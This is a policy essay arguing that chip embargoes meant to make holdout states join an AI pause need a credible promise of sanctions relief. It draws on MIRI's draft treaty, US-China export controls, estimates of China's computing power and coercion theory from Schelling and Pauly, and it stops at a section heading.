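# Credible sanctions relief as a condition for coercive chip denial to succeed

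## The proposal to use AI chips to make other states pause

An AI pause is an agreed or imposed halt to training AI systems above a stated level of computing power or capability. Its advocates worry mostly that companies developing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, will soon build systems nobody can control. If most states pause but one refuses to join and keeps developing frontier AI, that state, called a holdout, takes the lead, and the danger that motivated the pause remains.

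Some advocates would respond to holdouts with chip denial. A coalition of the states that control the chip supply would withhold AI chips, the machines that make them, or remote access to chips in data centres abroad. The most developed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligent AI built with present methods to cause human extinction. Its governance team published a draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents the treaty article by article, with commentary.

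Denial is partly meant to make a holdout change its mind, but a state may not stop if it doubts that stopping will end the denial. Relief means lifting, suspending or easing a sanction or export control in return for compliance. An offer of relief is a promise, and rival governments have reasons to distrust each other's promises.

### Why chips give a coalition leverage

Training a model takes an enormous number of simple arithmetic operations, which adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. A training run is usually measured by its total floating-point operations, or FLOP. Nvidia's H100 chip, a common yardstick, can do at most about 990 trillion of them a second. Scher and colleagues estimate that training gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model of 2025, took roughly 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One H100 at full speed would need about 160 years to do that, and a thousand at half speed would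 need about four months. This was not an especially large run. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft cites an estimate that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models on more than 10²⁵ FLOP, starting with GPT-4. Frontier training therefore takes thousands of specialised chips in one project, and these are hard to buy unnoticed and hard to replace.

In a companion post about states that stay outside the treaty, MIRI describes how few firms can make AI chips. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the vast majority of them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all of the processors, in only a couple of plants. Chipmakers need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to etch transistors small enough, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes these machines. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory that feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix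 and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate that market. Together, the governments of the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could block supply at each of these steps.

How long the leverage would last is less certain. China is trying to replicate each step, though MIRI judges its progress slow. A holdout would also start with whatever chips it already owned. These would wear out and become obsolete, so the pressure would build only over years. Meanwhile, better algorithms reduce the number of chips a holdout needs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power required for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, or 27 over three years. There is already some evidence that AI can progress despite restrictions. Bloomberg's *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* describes Chinese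 models as nearly as powerful as American ones, despite Washington's attempts to keep its most advanced technology from China.

### What the MIRI draft would do to states outside it

The draft proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and would monitor and approve those between 10²² and 10²⁴. They would also move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into supervised facilities. Smaller clusters can go unmonitored because even 16 H100s at full speed would need two years to reach the ban threshold. Scher and colleagues want the pause to cover every country because they think partial ones would fail quickly. They estimate that an American pause alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a US-China pause without global enforcement perhaps a couple of years before the next contender did.

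A treaty cannot bind a state that has not signed it, but the parties to this one would treat non-parties as if it did. Where unsupervised use of AI chips could lead to superintelligence, Article I reserves the right to own or operate them, and the capacity to manufacture them, for parties. It excludes all others "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth". Access would depend on membership, so even a state that had never trained a large model would lose access until it joined.

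Article II also requires the parties to assume that any developer exceeding the training limits without authorisation is aiming at superintelligence, whatever its stated purpose. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the limit. A holdout that repeated that run for ordinary commercial purposes would therefore be presumed to be seeking the superintelligence that the treaty exists to prevent.

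The denial itself has several layers, which MIRI lists in its post on holdouts:

- export controls on AI chips and on the specialised equipment for making them, with tracking of newly produced chips so that smugglers cannot divert them
- checks on how members' data centres use their chips, so that a holdout cannot rent the computing power it cannot buy
- restrictions on raw materials and other inputs to a holdout's own chip industry
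- bans on importing AI services developed in holdout states
- rules that forbid members' citizens and firms to fund, teach, equip or otherwise assist prohibited research anywhere in the world

The plan also has inducements, chiefly access to the coalition's supervised computing clusters, but it leans heavily on pressure.

Article XII would let the parties take escalating "protective actions" against a state or company that still appeared to be moving towards superintelligence. MIRI lists these in order as sanctions, cyber interdiction, and the seizure or disabling of hardware. The mildest, in MIRI's summary, are familiar tools such as trade and asset restrictions, visa bans and appeals to the UN Security Council. The most severe are targeted cyber and military operations against the facilities. Parties could use force only in an emergency or after exhausting the alternatives. They would have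 to publicly explain their actions, limit collateral harm, and end the operation once the targeted activity ceased. The treaty's Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would review whether the action had been necessary and proportionate.

That duty to stop is the closest the plan's pressure measures come to a promise that compliance will bring some benefit. The summary applies it to cyber and military action but mentions no matching duty to lift trade restrictions. Under Article I, a state that halted its training but stayed out of the treaty would still have no right to chips.

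MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as "good historical examples" of how the international community deals with states that pursue a dangerous technology against worldwide norms. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, built nuclear weapons and met crippling sanctions. Iran, in MIRI's description, is attempting to build them despite being a member of the treaty, and has suffered repeated sabotage. These are odd examples if the aim is to make a state stop, because North Korea kept its weapons and sabotage obstructs a programme without needing its owner's agreement. The passage also omits the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits in exchange for sanctions relief. Scher and colleagues concede that the non-proliferation regime has sometimes failed to prevent proliferation. That makes the nuclear record a warning as well as a model for their proposal, since they hold that a superintelligence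 treaty cannot fail even once because a single superintelligence built outside it would be comparable to a mass nuclear exchange.

A further difficulty is who the holdout would be. MIRI expects that outsiders would have almost no chance of making cutting-edge AI chips themselves, but it is describing a coalition that includes China. The holdouts would then be states with fewer chips and a great deal to lose from quarrelling with both powers. If China stayed out, the coalition would face a state with its own chip industry and frontier laboratories. This is much closer to the present situation, but the draft was not written for it.

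### Where Washington and Beijing stand

Neither government wants a pause. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who manages the Trump administration's AI relationship with China, said at a public event on September 8, 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026), which quotes him, notes that the remark could mean that Chinese cooperation would change the American position, or that it would change nothing. Trump's comments favour the second reading. When calls for a slowdown grew louder that month, he answered that "whoever wins AI, wins", and after meeting Xi Jinping in November he supported only "reasonable" regulation that did not destroy "trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026).

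China stated its position most sharply in response to Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who published an essay on September 12 arguing for a global slowdown. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, the essay also urged Washington to keep powerful AI chips and chipmaking tools out of Chinese hands, and to act against smugglers and the renting of computing power in foreign data centres. Two days later, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, as reported in the Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). An editorial in the state-backed Global Times went further, accusing Amodei of trying to curb China's AI through technological barriers and to preserve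 an American monopoly, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*.

Guo was rejecting a slowdown that came with a chip embargo. He did not explicitly rule out every slowdown, and it is hard to know how he would have answered one without an embargo. Still, Mint, drawing on Bloomberg, reports that senior executives in Chinese AI have generally not advocated slowing as a safety measure, and that Beijing treats AI as a source of growth and national power. There are also signs of concern about control. According to the Center for American Progress report, before talks planned for September the state broadcaster CCTV published what many observers took to be China's conditions. Washington would have to distinguish a "genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition", and to show that any rules bound its own companies first. Both conditions concern American good faith,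 and a coalition that denied China chips in the name of safety would have to meet something like them.

The United States and China have made only modest agreements on AI. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, the two governments announced a dialogue and published its purpose in nearly the same words, to "exchange views on risks and benefits" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). They also agreed on a channel for reporting serious AI incidents, though Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify. In November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). None of this commits either government to slowing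 AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). In Shenzhen on November 19, Trump and Xi also reached an understanding that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA reports that it appeared in no written statement.

The US continued to restrict chips during the talks. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on advanced chips and on Chinese firms' rental of computing power overseas. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that both the foreign and commerce ministries in Beijing objected. These measures are meant to keep America ahead, whereas the proposal would deny chips to make other states pause. Bessent had told a congressional committee in September that AI runs on chips in which America has a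 substantial lead, and that keeping them from other countries was therefore "very important", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balancing AI innovation and safety in race with China*. The US is not asking China to do anything in return for chips, and it has no intention of pausing itself.

No coalition now denies chips to enforce a pause. The MIRI plan describes a possible policy, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for it does not exist. That will could appear quickly after a serious accident, and there is already some pressure. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have signed a letter asking Washington to back international efforts to pace frontier development, according to the Center for American Progress.

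### The argument in four premises

The case that chip denial depends on believable relief runs as follows.

1. Chip denial meant to change a state's choice is coercion.
2. Coercion succeeds only if the target believes an assurance that the harm will end, or never come, if it complies.
3. In chip denial, that assurance is a promise of relief.
4. Present institutions struggle to make a promise of relief believable.

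If all four hold, a coalition that cuts off a holdout's chips without a credible offer to restore access should expect the holdout to keep developing frontier AI, because stopping would leave it with neither frontier AI nor chips.

Each premise is open to challenge. Denial can work without influencing a state's choices. MIRI writes that many of the problems with outsiders are "moot if they simply don't have the chips", and a coalition that could keep chips from a holdout would not need that state's consent or trust. But in the same post MIRI also recommends sticks that "raise the cost of staying outside", and that cost matters only if the state is still deciding whether to join.

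Whether chip denial needs a credible promise of relief to work is partly an empirical question. A government under enough pressure might give in to a coercer it distrusts, especially if it could resume the halted activity later without losing much. That seems less likely with frontier AI, because a state that pauses for two years may end up two years behind a rival that cheated.

The coalition might also be wrong to concentrate on promising relief. A holdout may care less about recovering its chip supply than about whether coalition members have themselves stopped training, or whether they will attack its data centres even if it complies.

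The credibility of a promise of sanctions relief depends heavily on who makes it and who else can break it. The Commerce Department tightened the rules on China in the same week that the two presidents met. A Chinese official weighing an offer of relief would have to consider how easily the same administration, or a later one, could tighten them again.

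## Is withholding chips coercion or prevention?

The argument's first premise is that chip denial meant to change a state's choice is coercion. This leaves open whether a particular ban is meant to change a state's choice, and whether a coalition could achieve its goals without changing anyone's choices. The economist Thomas Schelling drew the distinctions needed to settle both questions in *Arms and Influence* (1966), a study of how states use the power to hurt in bargaining.

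### Brute force, deterrence and compellence

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling separates brute force from coercion. A country uses brute force when it takes or keeps what it wants by overpowering resistance. It uses coercion when it gets the opponent to comply through the prospect of harm. Schelling says a country can deny access by strength alone, just as it can seize, disarm or confine. However, "brute force can only accomplish what requires no collaboration." If the opponent has to do something himself, even if only to stop, the country must give him a reason.

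The same act can serve either coercion or prevention, as Schelling illustrates with prison. If the aim is to keep criminals off the streets, success is measured by how many are locked up, but if the aim is to frighten people out of crime, prison succeeds when few need locking up. Similarly, a preventive chip ban succeeds for as long as it keeps chips from the target, while a coercive one succeeds when the target stops the behavior at issue and the ban can end.

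Coercion includes both deterrence and compellence, a word Schelling coined. Deterrence threatens harm to keep a target from starting something. Compellence threatens or inflicts harm until the target does something or stops what it is doing. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling explains that compelling is harder because the compelling state has to move first and keep up the pressure until the other side gives way, while a deterring state can set a limit and wait indefinitely.

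Compellence needs a deadline, because a target under open-ended pressure can keep putting off compliance, but the deadline must leave enough time to comply. It also needs an act of compliance that the coercer can see. A deterred state complies by carrying on as before, but a compelled state has to change course in view of others. Borghard (2021), in *Assumption #2*, a critique of American coercion published by the Atlantic Council, points out that appearing to capitulate damages the state's reputation. Finally, compellence needs a stopping point, because a demand to "go back" doesn't specify how far, unlike a demand to "stop where you are".

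Making a state halt AI development already under way is a difficult case of compellence. Schelling observes that "stop" is a clear demand when the activity is discrete, such as spy-plane flights, but a vague one when the activity is complex and hard to observe. AI development includes training runs, research on algorithms and everyday use of finished models, and a demand to stop could cover any of them. Compliance would also have to last, and Schelling argues that this requires a pledge, a hostage or the ability to repeat the threat. Keeping a state from starting its first frontier programme is deterrence, and should be easier.

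The political scientist Alexander George studied a narrower strategy, coercive diplomacy, in *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy* (1971), written with David Hall and William Simons. George used the term for defensive attempts to persuade an opponent to halt or undo something already begun, using threats or a little force, often alongside inducements. Its fullest form is the ultimatum, which combines a demand, a deadline and a threat. A looser form, which George called the gradual turning of the screw, raises the pressure in steps. MIRI's ladder of sanctions, cyber interdiction and seizure takes this looser form.

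Robert Pape's *Bombing to Win* (1996) compares two ways of coercing a state from the air. Punishment hurts its civilians or economy until the government gives in. Denial undermines the government's military strategy, so that it gives in because fighting on would achieve nothing. Pape concluded that denial worked better than punishment in conventional bombing campaigns.

Citing that finding in favour of chip denial would be a mistake, because Pape's "denial" means defeating a military strategy. Borghard also defines the term by an adversary's ability to reach its objectives on the battlefield. Chip denial withholds goods. If the target can get enough chips elsewhere to continue at greater expense, the ban works more like Pape's punishment. It resembles his denial only if it makes the whole programme futile.

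### Four tests for a chip ban

Withholding goods can certainly coerce. Schelling compares a blockade to a landlord who turns off a tenant's water and electricity instead of throwing him out. The pressure builds slowly, and the tenant decides when to leave. To tell whether a chip ban works this way, one can ask:

1. Is there a stated demand?
2. Can the target meet it?
3. Would meeting it end the ban?
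4. Who decides that the target has met it, and who can then lift the ban?

Schelling describes a case from June 1945 that passes all four tests. French troops under Charles de Gaulle had occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans, and announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as hostile. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew from the Aosta Valley. The demand was clear, the French were able to comply, and the word "until" specified when the pressure would end. Truman also controlled the supplies, which the French depended on completely, and the message worked.

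Current American chip controls fail the first test because Washington demands nothing of China in return for chips. Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, told a Senate committee in *AI and the American Dream* that the controls exist to preserve America's advantage in computing power. White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett came closer to a threat in November 2026. According to Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, he said that Washington would tighten the controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. That condition concerns smuggling. If China ended the smuggling, it might avoid new restrictions but would still face the existing ones.

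The MIRI draft does better. Its demand is that a government join the treaty and observe its limits, which the government could do by signing and placing its chips under supervision. Joining would restore some access to chips but merely stopping would not, so whether the draft passes the third test depends on what the coalition asks for. The fourth test is even harder to pass because several governments license the chips, the memory and the lithography machines, and a promise from one does not bind the others.

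### The case for keeping the chips away and promising nothing

A supporter of chip denial could accept all of this and reply that coercion is unnecessary. If a ban physically prevents frontier training, the holdout's beliefs about sanctions relief don't matter. The coalition also doesn't need to find out what the holdout values, set a deadline or judge whether it has complied.

The coalition might do better not to promise relief. Relief would send chips to a state that had recently wanted to build dangerous systems, and that state could restart its programme once it had restocked. A permanent ban does not require either side to trust the other. It might also persuade the holdout to give up without a reward, since a government that expects its programme to fail has reason to save the money and electricity. This would work much like Pape's denial, in which the target gives up because persisting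 is pointless.

There is good evidence that China is short of chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its output would match the combined peak speed of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, and Nvidia's would match that of 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power. Feith cites a lower estimate, of 1% to 2% of American production, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The institute also calculates that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would hold 21 to 49 times as much of the computing power made in 2026 as China.

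Chinese firms are short of chips. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch is far from over* reports that after the November restrictions on rented computing, Tencent warned that its next generation of models could take longer to develop, and Alibaba said it might scale back its data-centre expansion. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, was running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year.

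Prevention still needs the consent of the supplier governments, as Park (2026) argues in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, but the objection is only that the coalition can ignore the target.

### What prevention leaves untouched

Most of this evidence concerns the gap between two rivals. American policy is meant to keep the United States ahead, so a 25-fold advantage in chip output counts as success. A coalition enforcing a pause has to meet a stricter standard, because it needs every state outside it to stay below a fixed limit. A ban could therefore preserve a large American lead and still let a state exceed that limit.

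ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (2026) adds up the chips that Chinese firms have bought, smuggled, made and rented, and estimates the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on the computing that China's AI industry seems to need, is almost the same. This agreement makes the figure somewhat more credible, although both methods involve a good deal of guesswork.

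| Where China's computing power comes from | H100-equivalents | Range | What a complete embargo would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips imported legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Nothing; China has them |
| Chips smuggled in | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | Further deliveries, if enforcement works |
| Chips made by Chinese firms | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Future output, in part |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | China loses access |

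A perfectly enforced embargo would therefore remove a little over a third of the total. About 1.8 million H100-equivalents would remain inside China.

Enforcement has been far from perfect. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median is higher than ChinaTalk's. Trade records suggest that one smuggling route runs through Malaysia. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of those exports.

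China's domestic production is also growing. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to market data in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. An embargo can slow this growth because the chips need high-bandwidth memory, and China makes little of it. In Epoch AI's breakdown, about a third of Huawei's 2026 chips depend on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

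It is less clear whether pressure speeds up the Chinese chip industry in the long run. Feith thinks it doesn't, because Beijing was pursuing self-reliance long before the controls, and the controls deny it tools and know-how. But a scholar who advises the Chinese government told The Straits Times that the controls give China "a window period to grow ourselves". The answer may matter less than it seems for a coalition enforcing a pause, because Chinese factories keep producing chips on either view.

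Better algorithms are the hardest thing to withhold, because an export ban cannot take away a method that a holdout's own researchers developed. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that developers increasingly improve their models by using hardware more efficiently, and that export controls did not stop DeepSeek from releasing a highly competitive model at much lower cost than its American rivals.

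### How long existing chips would last

A rough calculation shows how much time the remaining chips could buy. Suppose that a holdout has 1.8 million H100-equivalents on its own soil when a complete embargo begins. To give prevention its best chance, suppose also that the holdout can make no new chips. The other assumptions are illustrative:

- The government assigns a quarter of its chips, 450,000, to frontier training.
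- The chips average 30% of an H100's peak speed of 990 trillion operations a second.
- A fifth of the surviving chips fail each year.
- A frontier model takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train, a hundred times the level that about 30 models had passed by 2025.
- The programme continues at full strength as long as it can finish such a run within six months.

At that speed, one chip performs about 4.7 × 10²¹ operations in six months, so a run needs roughly 214,000 chips. The holdout starts with 450,000, and the number still working after *t* years is 450,000 × 0.8*ᵗ*. The holdout could therefore continue for about 40 months before the number falls to 214,000.

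The holdout would have less time if it wanted to train larger models each year. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the holdout's training runs had to grow at the same rate, then after about eight months its chips could no longer finish a run within six months, though it could keep training with longer runs.

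The eight-month figure applies better to a race than to a pause. In a race, the holdout has to keep up with rivals whose supply of chips is growing. If the coalition has really paused, the holdout has nobody to keep up with, so its old stock of chips stays useful for much longer.

Better algorithms would extend the 40 months. If computing needs fell threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the holdout's requirements would shrink faster than its stock of chips. It could then keep reproducing models of today's standard until it had very few chips left.

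Domestic production would also extend the time. A loss of a fifth of 1.8 million chips in the first year is 360,000 chips. Huawei's estimated output for 2026 is more than double that. Even if Huawei produced only 1% as much as Nvidia in 2026, or 230,000 H100-equivalents, it would replace almost two-thirds of the loss.

Some of the example's assumptions favour the holdout. It lets all 450,000 chips work on one model, though they would probably be spread across many sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents, which would need 16 months to finish the run alone. Chinese chips may also perform worse than their specifications imply. ChinaTalk's conversion treats Huawei's Ascend 910C as 77% of an H100, but DeepSeek researchers put it at 60%, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit*. How close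 Chinese firms are to training frontier models entirely on domestic hardware is disputed. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* questions the technology company Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips.

These doubts matter much less for a pause with a low compute limit than they would if the aim were to keep China from catching up with American companies. At the same 30% of peak speed, the Horinger site could reach MIRI's ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 hours.

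### Small holdouts and large ones

The objection holds for a state with few chips and no domestic chip industry, as long as the concern is frontier training. With 20,000 H100-equivalents and the same failure rate, such a state could never complete a 10²⁷ FLOP training run, even if it ran every chip until it failed. The coalition could therefore keep the state out of frontier AI whether or not the state believed it would get sanctions relief.

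A low limit weakens even this case. A thousand H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under six weeks, and many universities and companies could plausibly own that many before an embargo began. The coalition would then have to remove or supervise chips already in the country, which would require either the government's cooperation or force.

The objection fails against a large state with its own chip industry. An embargo would slow China's programme and make it more expensive, which may be enough for American policy. But Beijing would still control 1.8 million H100-equivalents and the factories that make more. Unless the coalition were willing to destroy them, only the Chinese government could shut the programme down. It would have to decide that stopping left it better off, which would depend partly on whether it expected the embargo to end.

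## Why a believed threat is not enough

Schelling argues that the threat "One more step and I shoot" works only because it implies the promise "And if you stop I won't." A man who expects the gunman to fire either way has no reason to stop, and may rush him. Similarly, a holdout that is certain it will lose its chips if it keeps training has a reason to pause only if it expects pausing to spare or restore them.

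The political scientist Reid Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, calls this promise coercive assurance. He argues that scholars and governments have neglected it because they focus on making threats credible and severe. He counts, on average, thirteen times as many threats as assurances in the US National Security Strategy documents issued since 1987.

### The promise inside a threat

Pauly defines coercive assurance as a pledge not to punish the target once it has met the demand. It resembles general reassurance, in which a government promises a rival that it means no harm, as in a non-aggression pact. But a coercer can't honestly promise this, because it does mean harm unless the target gives way. Coercive assurance also resembles a promise to defend an ally, such as Washington might make to Taiwan if China threatened to retaliate for chip denial.

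People easily confuse inducements with coercive assurance because they often describe lifting sanctions as a carrot. Pauly treats it as the end of a punishment. In MIRI's plan, access to the coalition's supervised clusters would be an inducement for a state that had never owned advanced chips, because the state would gain something new. A promise to resume sales to a state the coalition had cut off would be coercive assurance. An inducement doesn't address the target's fear that the punishment will continue. The coalition could offer China investment or research partnerships and still leave it expecting a permanent embargo.

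Some threats contain no assurance, not even an unspoken one. A senior Bush administration official, asked what Iran should learn from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, replied, "Take a number." Iran could fully believe this threat and still not know what would keep it safe.

Assurance is easier in deterrence than in compellence. A coercer that has not yet acted only has to promise to keep holding back, and its present inaction supports that promise. In compellence the harm may already have begun, so the coercer has to promise to change its own behaviour. Schelling adds that a state told to move back a mile also wants to know that it won't then be told to move back another, which is hard to prove in advance.

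### The target's choice as a formula

Pauly draws the choice as a decision tree in which the coercer can punish after either answer. A short inequality captures the same logic. It needs four quantities:

- *P*, the harm that the coercer threatens
- *C*, the cost to the target of complying
- *t*, the chance that the target suffers the harm if it defies
- *r*, the chance that the target suffers the harm if it complies

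Defiance has an expected cost of *t* × *P*. Compliance costs *C* for certain, plus an expected *r* × *P*. The target does better by complying only if *t* × *P* is greater than *C* + *r* × *P*, or

(*t* − *r*) × *P* > *C*.

The target's decision depends on the gap between *t* and *r*, which is how much compliance changes its chance of harm. All four values are the target's own estimates, so a coercer's sincere intention to keep its word doesn't help the coercer until the target believes it.

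Suppose an embargo would do a holdout 100 units of harm and pausing would do it 30. The holdout thinks it has a 90% chance of suffering the embargo if it defies. If it sees only a 20% chance that the embargo would continue after it paused, pausing reduces its expected harm from the embargo by (0.9 − 0.2) × 100 = 70 units. That is more than the 30 units of harm from pausing, so it complies. If it puts that chance at 70%, pausing reduces the expected harm by only (0.9 − 0.7) × 100 = 20 units, so it defies even though it believes the threat just as firmly.

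A coalition focused only on its threat might make the embargo harsher, but raising the harm to 140 would increase the gap only to 28, which is still too little. With the harm back at 100, making the embargo certain if the holdout defied the coalition would increase the gap to exactly 30, so the holdout would still gain nothing by complying. If the coalition instead persuaded the holdout that the chance of punishment after compliance was 50% rather than 70%, the gap would be 40 and the holdout would pause.

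Assurance cannot help when *C* is greater than *P*. Even a certain threat and a perfectly trusted promise will then fail, because complying spares the target at most *P*. *Coercion, Survival, and War* attributes some failures to demands that are too severe for the threats behind them, which in the formula means a large *C*. A government that agreed with Trump that "whoever wins AI, wins" might consider pausing worse than anything an embargo could inflict. The coalition would then have to make the pause itself less harmful to the target, for example by showing that its own members had also paused.

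Among other simplifications, the formula assumes that the target is risk-neutral, meaning that it treats a 50% chance of losing 100 as exactly as bad as a certain loss of 50. Real leaders may gamble to avoid a certain loss, or accept a large loss to avoid a small chance of disaster. The formula also allows only one demand and one answer. Sechser's simple model in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* has a similar limit, and he notes that in real negotiations the target can make a counteroffer. In his model, the coercer chooses how much to demand, so it partly determines *C*.

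Finally, the formula assumes that punishment does the same harm whether or not the target has complied. A holdout that had surrendered chips and closed laboratories might suffer more from a continued embargo than one that had kept them. Suppose the harm is 100 after defiance but 150 after compliance, and the chance of punishment after compliance is 50%. The expected loss is then 90 from defiance and 30 + 75 = 105 from compliance. The holdout defies, though it would have complied if the harm were 100 in both cases. Compliance that is hard to reverse therefore requires a stronger promise of relief.

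### Why stronger threats can weaken the promise

In the example, *t* and *P* rose while *r* stayed fixed, which coercers often can't arrange. Pauly's assurance dilemma is that steps that make a coercer's threat more believable tend to make its promise less believable. Military and economic power have this effect, because little can stop a very strong state from hurting a target that has already given in. Commitments that take the decision out of the coercer's hands have the same effect.

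Suppose the coalition's governments, worried that the holdout doubts their resolve, write the embargo into law. This raises the chance that the holdout will suffer the embargo if it defies them from 90% to 100%. But several legislatures would now have to vote for relief, so the holdout's estimate of the chance that it will be punished even if it complies rises from 20% to 70%. The gap between the two chances falls from 70 percentage points to 30, and the holdout no longer has a reason to comply. The governments could avoid this by keeping relief easy to grant, but then the holdout might conclude that they would soon give up the embargo.

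Some coercers never intend to keep their promise to spare a target that complies. Pauly points out that Japan kept negotiating with the United States in 1941 after it had decided on war. A coercer may also want to make an example of its target. In 1975, after Cambodia seized the crew of an American ship, the Mayaguez, Henry Kissinger argued for air strikes as a lesson to others, even once the crew's release was secure.

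Sincere coercers have trouble too. Pauly identifies three reasons why their targets may expect punishment anyway, and pairs each with a remedy.

#### Several demands behind one punishment

A coercer often wants many things from a rival. If the same sanctions enforce all of its demands, the target may give way on one and still suffer because of the others. Schelling noticed the same problem with his children, who defied him if they saw that he was "mad already". Pauly proposes attaching each demand to its own punishment, so that a single concession brings some relief. This usually means setting priorities and disappointing domestic groups that care more about the other demands. An insincere coercer has little reason to do either, so the effort also suggests good faith.

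Separating a chip embargo tied to a pause from other disputes is particularly difficult because the embargo would cover many of the products that Washington already withholds from China. Even if the coalition wrote a separate rule for the pause and promised to repeal it, China would get nothing in return for pausing if the other rule still covered the same products. For the promise to have any value, the coalition would have to identify chips it was willing to sell to China once China had paused, even if other disputes remained.

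#### Several governments able to punish

In August 1757, during the Seven Years' War, the British garrison of Fort William Henry surrendered to the French on terms that let it leave. France's Native allies had travelled hundreds of miles to fight for plunder and felt the French had cheated them of it. They attacked the departing columns and caused dozens of casualties. In Pauly's account, the French had not planned the attack but had lost control of their coalition.

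A coalition member that wants more from the target than its partners do is a potential spoiler, able to keep or restore the pressure despite the coercer's promise to lift it. Legislatures can also be spoilers. In 2017 Congress restricted the president's ability to lift sanctions it had imposed on Russia over election interference. Coercers can manage spoilers by giving them something in return for their agreement, keeping them out of the negotiations or limiting their legal power to interfere. The Obama administration used some of these methods before the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran.

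An additional member can also strengthen the promise. Pauly notes that a partner with smaller demands can reassure the target, because it may keep honouring a deal that another member breaks. This can work for sanctions on oil or banking, where one country's customers or lenders can partly replace another's. It works less well for chips, because the main countries in the supply chain supply different parts of the same product. Dutch sales of lithography machines, for example, could not make up for an American refusal to sell Nvidia processors.

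If the coalition promised to restore full access to chips, memory and machines, the governments of all four main supplier countries would have to deliver. If each had a 90% chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance that all four would deliver is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. In practice their decisions would be linked, since a change of policy in Washington would put pressure on the other three, so the target would worry more about Washington than about four separate governments.

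#### Concessions that reveal too much

A target state may also fear what its compliance would reveal. Admitting to past violations can convince the coercer that the target is more dangerous or dishonest than it had thought, and lead it to demand more. Pauly compares the target to a suspect under interrogation who admits only what the police already know. He proposes that the coercer share what it knows, because confessing is less risky when the target can see that it would reveal nothing new.

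A pause would raise this problem almost at once, because a holdout would have to declare its chips to show that it had stopped using them. China's declaration would include smuggled chips and might expose the companies and officials who had obtained them. ChinaTalk's highest estimate of the smuggled stock is about seven times its lowest. Governments may have better figures, but if their estimates are nearly as uncertain, they can't credibly tell Beijing that they already know what it would declare. The coalition could instead promise not to punish anyone for chips declared by a certain date. Beijing might doubt that promise too, but it could check fairly easily whether the coalition was keeping it.

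### The fear of a second demand

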